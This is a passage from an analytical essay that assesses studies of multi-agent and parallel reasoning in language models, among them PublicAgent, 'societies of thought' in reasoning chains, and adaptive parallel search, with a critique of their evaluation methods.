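In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) argue that specialised agents help however strong the model is. Their system answers questions about public data, such as which part of Washington has the most electric cars. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes a report, while a coordinator manages the process. The researchers removed one agent at a time and left the coordinator to do that agent's work. An AI judge compared reports from the full and reduced systems on 50 questions. With the model that scored highest, the full system won 97.5% of the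 comparisons on average.

This is weak evidence that many streams beat one. The agents mostly worked in sequence, each using the previous agent's results, and the reduced system was still a team, just missing one specialist. A fair test would compare the full team with a single agent designed to do the whole job with the same tools and computation. Only the analysis agent used the system's tool for running code, so removing that agent also removed an important ability unless the coordinator took over the tool.

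The judging also favoured the full system, because the criteria for completeness closely matched the jobs of the four agents. The judge compared how well each report covered clarifying the question, finding data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. It rated factual quality by whether a report was consistent and supported its claims, without checking the answer against a known correct one.

Montazeri and colleagues also measured a model's strength by how well it did inside their full system. A model that happened to suit the system would therefore count as strong, and would probably lose more when an agent was missing. By their measure, the open model GPT OSS 120B was stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini, the full system won only about 70% of the comparisons, about the same as with the smaller GPT-4o Mini. These results leave open whether the benefit shrinks or lasts as models improve.

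### Several voices in one chain of thought

A single stream might get some of the benefits of a debate by arguing with itself. Before answering, reasoning models write a long chain of thought in which they often question an idea, defend it or suggest another. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason better because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. The researchers used another language model to identify distinct voices in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

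These voices share all their memory, since each can refer to everything the others have written. But they take turns, like characters in a novelist's dialogue, so the model still has one stream of thought. The number of voices also depends partly on how the other model divides up the text. If the theory is right, it is evidence against needing many streams, because one stream can produce useful disagreement without sending messages.

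Other researchers have trained models to split their reasoning into streams that actually run at the same time. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned when to start several parallel searches, which returned their results to the main one. With about 20,000 tokens in total, it solved 80.1% of the puzzles, compared with 66.6% for a model that ran a single search.

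This is better evidence for parallel streams than most comparisons of teams, because the total number of tokens was the same. But the puzzle suits parallel streams well, since one line of search can start with 8 + 2 while another starts with 8 × 2, and neither depends on the other's results until one succeeds. The main line also controls when the search splits and how the results are used, so the model is closer to a coordinator with workers than to a scattered mind.

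A version of Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind said it explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. But the announcement gave no score for a single stream given the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from the score how much the parallel streams contributed.
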